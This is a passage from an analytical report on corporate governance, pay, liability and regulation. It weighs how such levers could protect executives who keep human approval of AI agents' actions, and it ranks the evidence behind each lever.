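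This dispute is about the third choice, since Anthropic had already supplied the technology and wanted to limit what it could do without human control. That makes it a more direct example of a penalty for cautious deployment than the dismissals or activist campaigns. But the government's reasons are contested. The appeals court's majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, while a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes both rulings in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

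An ordinary customer, such as a retailer, can buy elsewhere if it dislikes a supplier's limits, but only a government can label the supplier a security risk. The penalty fell on Anthropic rather than on its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who was still running the company in November 2026.

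## Governance levers that could protect cautious deployment

Executives who care mainly about their jobs will keep human approval of AI agents only if dropping it puts those jobs at greater risk than keeping it. Companies, courts and governments can change that balance by making cautious executives harder to dismiss, increasing the penalties for carelessness, or slowing down rivals as well. No known study has tested any of these methods on AI agents, so the evidence comes from related outcomes such as patents, investment and workplace injuries.

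### Making executives harder to remove

A staggered board gives an executive time, because if shareholders elect a third of the directors each year, an activist needs two annual meetings to win a majority. Takeover defenses such as the poison pill keep out hostile bidders. Dual-class shares give the strongest protection, because founders' shares carry extra votes. According to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026), founders controlled 60.8% of the votes at Meta and 52.9% at Alphabet, though they owned less than 20% of each company's economic value.

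Such protection favors caution only if it reduces the risk of dismissal for weak results by a larger proportion than the risk of dismissal after an incident. In the earlier model, the executive dropped the approvals unless an incident was more than 6% likely in a year. Suppose a staggered board halves both the added risk of dismissal from caution, to 1.5 percentage points, and the chance of dismissal after an incident, to 25%. The threshold is still 6%, so the executive makes the same choice.

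Research on takeover defenses has mostly asked whether protected managers innovate more, and the two best-known answers conflict. *Do Hostile Takeovers Stifle Innovation?* (Atanassov, 2013) found that companies produced fewer and less-cited patents after their states passed antitakeover laws. Most of the decline came two or more years after the laws passed. The decline was smaller where large shareholders, pension funds, debt or competition kept managers under pressure. This fits Bertrand and Mullainathan's finding that protected managers preferred a quiet life.

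*Do Antitakeover Provisions Spur Corporate Innovation?* (Chemmanur and Tian, 2018) reached the opposite conclusion by studying shareholder votes on proposals to remove companies' takeover defenses. A company where such a proposal wins 51% of the vote should closely resemble one where it wins 49%, so chance largely decides which comes under pressure to drop its defenses. The estimates imply that companies where the proposal narrowly passed had roughly 45 to 50% fewer patents in each of the next three years than those where it narrowly failed. The effect was stronger in competitive industries and at companies that outsiders found hard to judge.

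That estimate rests on at most 233 votes. Among votes within two percentage points of the threshold, where the comparison should be fairest, Chemmanur and Tian could no longer distinguish the effect from chance, probably because so few votes were that close.

Karpoff and Wittry (2013) repeated Atanassov's analysis with controls for other state laws and court decisions in *Institutional and political economy considerations in natural experiments*, an early version of their paper on antitakeover laws. The link between business combination laws and patents disappeared, except at the few companies that had lobbied for the laws. But patents were lower where states had passed laws supporting poison pills. The reanalysis therefore weakens Atanassov's evidence but doesn't show that protection helps innovation.

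Chemmanur and Tian also found that takeover defenses were associated with higher company value only at companies that innovated intensively, and with lower value at the vast majority that did not. None of these studies measured how carefully managers supervised a technology, and patents are a poor measure of caution because an executive who pursues a new invention is taking a risk. Protection can also shelter executives who are reckless or idle. Snap's founders still cut staff and expanded their use of AI after an activist investor's letter, even though no outside shareholder could remove them.

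Investors are trying to remove these protections. Mishra (2026), in *2026 U.S. Proxy Season in Focus*, reports that proposals to end staggered boards won 82.7% support on average in the first half of 2026. Proposals to end dual-class shares won only 28.4%, but founders' votes lowered that figure. These proposals received 26.5% at Meta and 31.2% at Alphabet. That is roughly two-thirds of the votes founders did not control, assuming everyone voted and the founders voted against.

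A founder can still demand protection before a company goes public. Mantel and Reda (2026) describe in *Shareholder Activism – 2026 Mid-Year Review* how SpaceX's listing plans gave Elon Musk enough votes to decide any shareholder vote. The chief executive of an established company with ordinary shares is unlikely to get the same terms.

### Pay that waits for results

Boards can also change how much executives earn by rushing to adopt technology. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models a manager who chooses each year between a familiar method and a new one that may be better or worse.

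Suppose a familiar method succeeds half the time. A new one has a 45% chance of success in the first year, and if it succeeds, its estimated chance rises to 70% in the second. A manager who tries the new method, and returns to the familiar one if it fails, can expect 1.04 successes over two years, compared with 1.00 for a manager who never tries it. Shareholders should want the trial, but it makes the manager more likely to fail in the first year, so a board that punishes early failure will discourage it.

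Manso's solution is a contract that tolerates or even rewards early failure and pays well for later success. A manager who does badly and then well should earn more than one who does the reverse. Boards can approximate this with stock options that executives cannot exercise for years, generous severance and some protection from dismissal. In a laboratory experiment, Manso and Florian Ederer found that people explored more when their pay tolerated early failure and rewarded later success.

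For most companies, AI agents are the new method, so this contract would encourage executives to try them. It would protect a limited trial, in which people approve the agents' actions while the company learns how often the agents make mistakes. It would give less protection to an executive who waits, because in the model only a trial produces information, though real companies can also learn by watching their rivals.

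*Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2013) provides better evidence that the timing of pay matters. It examines how companies invested in quarters when many of the chief executive's shares and options were due to vest. Boards had usually set these dates years earlier, so current business conditions are unlikely to explain them. Executives tend to sell shares once they vest, so they have a reason to want a high share price then.

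When the amount of equity vesting was one standard deviation larger, annualized investment growth was lower by 0.2% of the company's assets, or about $20 million for a company with $10 billion in assets. Companies were also more likely to issue optimistic earnings forecasts in quarters when more equity vested, and executives' share sales clustered just afterward.

Edmans and colleagues found no improvement in costs or sales growth when investment fell, though they would have expected one if companies had been cutting waste in a general drive for efficiency. The effect was also generally weaker where companies had more large shareholders, who have reason to look beyond the current quarter's earnings.

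An executive about to sell shares has a similar reason to cut human approvals, because their cost appears immediately and their benefit may not appear for years. Longer vesting should weaken that temptation. But it could also speed up adoption, because a new AI system also costs money before it brings benefits.

A three-year vesting period may be too short. ISS-Corporate's *2026 U.S. Proxy Season* (2026) describes three-year vesting as increasingly standard, but adds that investors may come to favor longer periods or a requirement to hold shares after they vest. The agent in the earlier example takes 1,000 actions a day and makes a disastrous error once in a million actions. There is a one-in-three chance that it has not made such an error after three years, when the executive can sell. After ten years, the chance is below 3%.

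A clawback lets a company recover pay it has already given an executive. US stock exchanges have required listed companies to have a clawback policy since 2023, but only for pay based on financial results the company later had to correct. An AI agent could lose hundreds of millions of dollars without making any past accounts wrong, so the required clawback would not apply. Boards can adopt broader policies. Wells Fargo took back or canceled about $69 million of former chief executive John Stumpf's pay after employees opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. A board might find it harder to claw back pay for an honest misjudgment about AI than for such widespread misconduct.

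### Safety targets and AI targets

A board could tie part of executives' annual bonuses to the safe use of AI agents. *What Companies Reward*, by Hodgson and Jones, found that just over half of large US companies used both financial and nonfinancial targets in annual bonuses in 2025, though financial results still typically determined 70 to 75% of the payout. Nonfinancial targets were uncommon in long-term pay, which would be better suited to accounting for rare accidents.

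Tying executive pay to safety targets has a discouraging record. Energy companies did this more after the Massey Energy mine explosion and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, but the trade publication EHS Daily Advisor found no measurable effect on worker safety. One company linked 10% of executive pay to its incident rate, which was nearly double the median. *Tying Safety Performance to Incentive Pay Can Backfire* (Fitzpatrick, 2018) warns that employees may stop reporting accidents that would reduce their bonuses.

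Many companies cannot audit everything their AI agents do, so a target based on the number of incidents found would reward a company for not looking for them. The board could instead have testers plant dangerous requests and reward executives according to how many of those requests reviewers catch.

So far, boards that mention AI in pay plans mostly reward its use. Haggerty's *AI in Incentive Plans* reviewed about 2,500 US companies' filings from 2026 and found 58 that included AI in executive incentives. Only about seven had an explicit AI measure. Most of the 58 rewarded adoption, new capabilities or wider transformation, though a few also considered how well executives managed the risks. One industrial company replaced an environmental and social target with one for AI adoption, worth about 5% of the annual bonus. Ralph Lauren planned a similar change, according to *AI as a Performance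 Metric* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance).

These targets may have little effect in either direction. *Beyond ESG* (Gantchev, 2024) found that the choice of pay measures did not appear to change executives' payouts much. Companies seemed to use the measures mainly to get shareholders to agree to the pay and the strategy.

### Patient owners and public purposes

Cautious executives are safer from dismissal when shareholders understand why a year was weak. Aghion and colleagues found that institutional ownership made executives less likely to be dismissed after profits fell. Companies can try to attract such owners by explaining their plans, but they can't choose who buys their shares.

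Diversified shareholders have another reason to favor caution, because they own many of the companies that an accident would hurt. Suppose that dropping approval requirements for AI would earn a bank an expected $100 million but cost other listed companies an expected $300 million. A fund that owns 5% of every company would gain $5 million from the bank and lose $15 million on the rest, so it should oppose the change, while an investor who owns only the bank should support it. The fund would still ignore harm to people and organizations outside its portfolio, and its managers may not study one bank's AI controls closely enough to notice the problem.

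A company can also write a wider purpose into its charter. Directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company materially affects. This helps most when caution would cost shareholders money even in the long run, or when a bidder offers a high price. An ordinary Delaware board that sells control for cash must seek the best price for shareholders, while the board of a public benefit corporation may also consider what the buyer would do with the company.

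Benefit corporation law permits caution but does little to enforce it. Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance competing interests, and they must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Shareholders also still elect the board and can vote to give up benefit corporation status. Musk's AI company xAI, which began as a benefit corporation in Nevada, dropped that status in 2024.

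Anthropic, a Delaware public benefit corporation, added a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. They hold a special class of shares that lets them elect some of the directors, and Anthropic designed this power to grow until they could choose a majority. A board majority can hire and dismiss the chief executive, so the trust could protect a cautious leader from impatient investors or replace a reckless one. But the trustees do not run the company, and a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust without their consent.

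There is no public example of the trust overruling investors or executives on safety. OpenAI's directors were also legally independent of investors in 2023, but they could not keep Sam Altman out once most of the staff threatened to leave.

### Directors' duty to monitor

Directors who never ask about a company's central risks can face a lawsuit. Delaware law requires them to make a good-faith effort to set up a system for monitoring such risks and to respond to warnings. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the state's supreme court applied this duty to the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, whose contaminated ice cream had killed three people. A shareholder alleged that the board had no committee for food safety, no regular discussion of it and no procedure for managers to report problems. The court let the case proceed because food safety was "mission critical" to a company that made only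 ice cream.

Boeing's shareholders used the same argument after the 737 MAX crashes. They alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and did not discuss it regularly. In 2021 a Delaware judge let their claim against the directors proceed. The parties settled for $237.5 million, and Boeing agreed to add a director with experience in aviation safety. The directors lost time and reputation, but insurers paid the settlement for them.

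The duty is narrower than these cases suggest. Shareholders have to show bad faith, which is much harder than showing that directors made a poor decision. Delaware courts have also applied the duty mainly to legal violations. Shareholders sued the directors of SolarWinds after hackers used the company's software to break into its customers' systems. A judge dismissed the case in 2022, partly because the shareholders did not allege that the company had broken the law.

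A hospital group whose board never received a report on AI agents that order drugs might therefore be vulnerable, but a retailer whose agents overpay suppliers probably would not be. In either case, directors could discuss the risk every quarter, accept it and still comply fully with the duty. The duty gives a cautious executive a reason to raise the risk with the board, but no protection from directors who hear the warning and still want to move faster.

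In 2025 Delaware also limited which internal records shareholders can demand before they sue. Such records had supplied much of the evidence against the directors of Blue Bell and Boeing.

### What directors know about AI

Directors who understand AI should be better at telling a sensible precaution from needless delay, but they might also press for faster adoption. The study of shareholder letters by Filatotchev and colleagues found that investors rewarded digital ambitions more when directors had digital expertise, which gives some reason to expect that expertise favors ambition. No known study has tested whether directors' expertise also leads to better controls.

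AI may reduce what boards learn from their executives. The theoretical model in *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2025) starts with a chief executive who sometimes needs the directors' advice. Asking for it is risky because it suggests that the executive lacks ability, and the board may look for a replacement. Shareholders who want executives to speak up therefore choose a board that is somewhat reluctant to fire them.

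An AI adviser lets the chief executive get help in private. In the simplest case, the executive can solve half of all problems alone and might take the other half to the board. If AI can solve 60% of that half, only 20% of all problems are left for the board. To persuade the executive to share them, shareholders choose an even friendlier board. Chief executives then become harder to dismiss, and they earn less because their jobs are safer.

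If Ferreira and Li are right, AI will give cautious executives some protection without any change in the law, but it will also protect reckless ones, and directors will know less about what either is doing. Giving the board its own AI tools offsets this only partly, unless the tools help directors considerably more than they help the executive. Nobody has yet tested the model on data. It also assumes that shareholders design the board to get the best from the executive, so it does not predict what happens when an activist wants quick results.

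### Shareholder proposals on AI

Shareholders can ask for more caution through proposals at the annual meeting, but these are usually advisory. Mishra counted 18 proposals on AI at US companies by the end of June 2026, of which 13 reached a vote. Average support was 7.8%, down from 10.4% a year earlier. By contrast, support for shareholder proposals on all subjects rose from 24.3% to 27.9% (Randall, 2026, *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low*).

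Support has fallen furthest at the companies where AI matters most. Glass Lewis reports these averages for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta:

| Year | Average support |
|---|---|
| **2024** | 21.4% |
| **2025** | 9.8% |
| **2026** | 7.6% |

Founders' votes lower the support that shareholder proposals receive at Alphabet and Meta. A proposal on the use of outside data to train AI won 12.3% of the vote at Alphabet and 10.2% at Meta. On the same assumptions as before, that was about 26% of the votes founders did not control at each company, which is close to the market average but far from a majority.

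The most popular AI proposal at the three companies won 18.4% support at Amazon. It was about how data centers would affect the company's climate targets. A proposal to make Alphabet's audit committee responsible for AI won only 3.7%. Glass Lewis thinks investors hesitate to overrule a board on how it organizes its work unless they see a clear failure. Some may also have worried that audit committees already have too much to do.

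These votes are therefore weak evidence that investors oppose caution with AI agents. *2026 Shareholder Proposal Trends* (Patterson, Harrison and Kalb, 2026) lists the proposals' usual subjects as board oversight, unethical use of data, false information, and effects on jobs and the environment. Human approval of agents' actions is not among them. But the votes suggest that diversified ownership has not yet produced much pressure for caution. The three largest index fund managers hold roughly a fifth of a typical large US company, so with average support below 8%, they must have opposed most of these proposals.

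Companies can also keep shareholder proposals off the ballot more easily than before. In November 2025 the SEC largely stopped ruling on whether companies could exclude them. Amazon tried to exclude seven proposals in 2026, and none reached a vote. A year earlier, SEC staff had agreed with only five of Amazon's twelve attempts to exclude proposals. Shareholders can sue, and Patterson and colleagues report that those who did often succeeded, but few will pay for a lawsuit over a proposal likely to win 8% of the vote.

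Activist funds have more power, and they use the word "oversight" differently. Mantel and Reda report that these funds called for board oversight of AI "to drive improved performance". A board that answers this demand might watch its AI projects more closely to speed them up.

### Rules that bind every rival

All of these levers leave a cautious company at a disadvantage if its rivals move faster. A rule that applies to everyone removes most of that disadvantage. In the earlier model, when rivals deployed agents freely, the executive kept the approvals only if the yearly chance of an incident was above 6%. That threshold fell to 1% when rivals waited too.

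The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010 after the Flash Crash, requires brokers that send orders to US exchanges to have automatic controls. These must block orders that exceed preset credit limits or look like mistakes. Each broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. Because the rule applies to all these brokers, none can gain speed over its competitors by dropping the checks, at least if the SEC enforces it.

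The Knight Capital case shows that the rule's effect depends heavily on enforcement. The rule had been in force for about a year when Knight's software failed, and the SEC discovered the missing controls only afterward. In 2015 the SEC fined Goldman Sachs $7 million over a similar failure in 2013, when the firm sent thousands of mispriced options orders. There is no known estimate of how many accidents the rule has prevented.

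A similar rule for AI agents could require companies to block any payment above a set amount until a person or a separate system checks it. Automatic limits would not depend on a tired reviewer noticing a problem. They would suit payments and trades better than work such as legal advice, where a dangerous mistake does not show up as an unusually large number.

### Liability and insurance

Liability makes a company pay for harm to others without telling it which precautions to take. In the earlier example of an incident that does $4 billion of harm, mostly to outsiders, full liability would give shareholders a reason to want the approvals once the yearly chance of the incident exceeded 0.5%, rather than 2%. But a company worth $500 million could not pay more than it was worth, and its shareholders would ignore most of the harm beyond that amount.

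Insurance can turn a rare loss into a visible yearly cost. In an earlier example, a company spent $2 million a year on approvals that saved it $5 million a year on average, but its accounts usually showed only the cost. If an insurer charges companies that keep approvals $5 million less a year, the accounts show a net saving of $3 million, and the executive can use those figures to defend the approvals.

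Research on workplace injuries provides some evidence that such levers can work. Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel found more injuries at companies that met or barely beat analysts' earnings forecasts, probably because managers under pressure increased workloads or neglected safety. Among these companies, injury rates were 4.8% lower in states where injuries raised insurance premiums more, according to the public health blog The Pump Handle. Strong unions and large government contracts also weakened the link between earnings pressure and injuries.

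This evidence is unusually relevant because it concerns precautions under pressure from investors, though states with higher premiums may differ in other ways. Insurers also have long records of workplace injuries but little experience with AI agents, which some would rather not cover. In January 2026 the insurance data company Verisk introduced standard wording that lets insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. An exclusion leaves the company with the risk but without a yearly premium it could show shareholders as the price of that risk.

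### Europe's postponed duties

The European Union's AI Act would require human oversight of AI in uses it classes as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring. Companies that deploy these systems would have to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. Many ordinary business agents, including those that pay invoices, would not count as high-risk.

The duties were to begin in August 2026 for most listed uses. An amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A company that had prepared on time paid for its controls at least 16 months before its rivals had to. Executives who expect another delay will have less reason to prepare early.

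### Proposals to pace AI development

In the July 2026 open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown, with support from Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block dangerous training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

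Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) reports that they suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to manipulate. A common limit fails if each developer can choose a measure that makes its own model appear to be within the limit.

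These proposals address competition among developers. They would do little for a retailer deciding whether to keep requiring human approval of its agents' actions, because its rivals could still let existing agents work unsupervised. If new models came out more slowly, retailers would have more time to learn how current models fail, but only a rule about deployment would require them to use that time carefully.

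A voluntary agreement could also break US antitrust law, which restricts deals between competitors to limit what they produce. Good intentions are not a sufficient defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Suspicion is reasonable because companies can also use such agreements to avoid spending on safety. In 1969 the US government accused carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and they settled without admitting it.

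Competitors may lawfully ask the government for a rule and obey one it imposes. Amodei's proposed law therefore carries less antitrust risk than a private agreement among developers that the government hasn't authorized.

But a law can also protect established companies from competition. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". If compliance cost $50 million a year, it would take 0.5% of revenue from a developer that earns $10 billion and 50% from one that earns $100 million. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by applying the rules only to the most capable models, which few small companies can afford to train. A waiting period might even hurt the leaders more than their rivals, because it would give the rivals time to catch up. Sacks's charge is a reason to examine who would pay for each rule,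 but it does not show that the rules are unnecessary.

### How the levers compare

The table ranks the levers by how well the evidence supports their use to protect cautious deployment. Even the strongest evidence is indirect.

| Lever | Strength of evidence | What the evidence covers | Main way it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Liability and insurance** | Moderate | Injuries at companies under earnings pressure | Insurers exclude AI, or companies cannot pay for the harm |
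| **Longer vesting** | Moderate | Investment cuts when executives' shares vest | It encourages faster adoption as well as better controls |
| **Patient large shareholders** | Moderate | Innovation, and dismissals after profits fall | They tolerate bold projects but not caution |
| **Takeover defenses and staggered boards** | Conflicting | Patents and company value | They protect reckless and idle executives too |
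| **Deployment rules for all rivals** | Strong in theory, little measurement | The market access rule and a few failures under it | Weak enforcement, delay or foreign competition |
| **Directors' duty to monitor** | Limited | Court cases after disasters | Directors monitor the risk and still choose speed |
| **Safety targets and clawbacks** | Weak | Safety records in the energy industry, and individual cases | Staff hide incidents, or the clawback does not apply |
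| **AI expertise and AI tools for boards** | Mostly theoretical | A model of what executives tell directors | Directors use their knowledge to demand faster adoption |
| **Public benefit status and trusts** | Almost none | Legal powers, not results | Shareholders change the structure, or staff and investors resist |
| **Shareholder proposals on AI** | Unfavorable so far | Votes from 2024 to 2026 | Few investors support them, and boards can ignore them |
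| **Agreements to pace AI development** | Untested | Proposals made in 2026 | Antitrust law, poor measurement or capture by the leaders |
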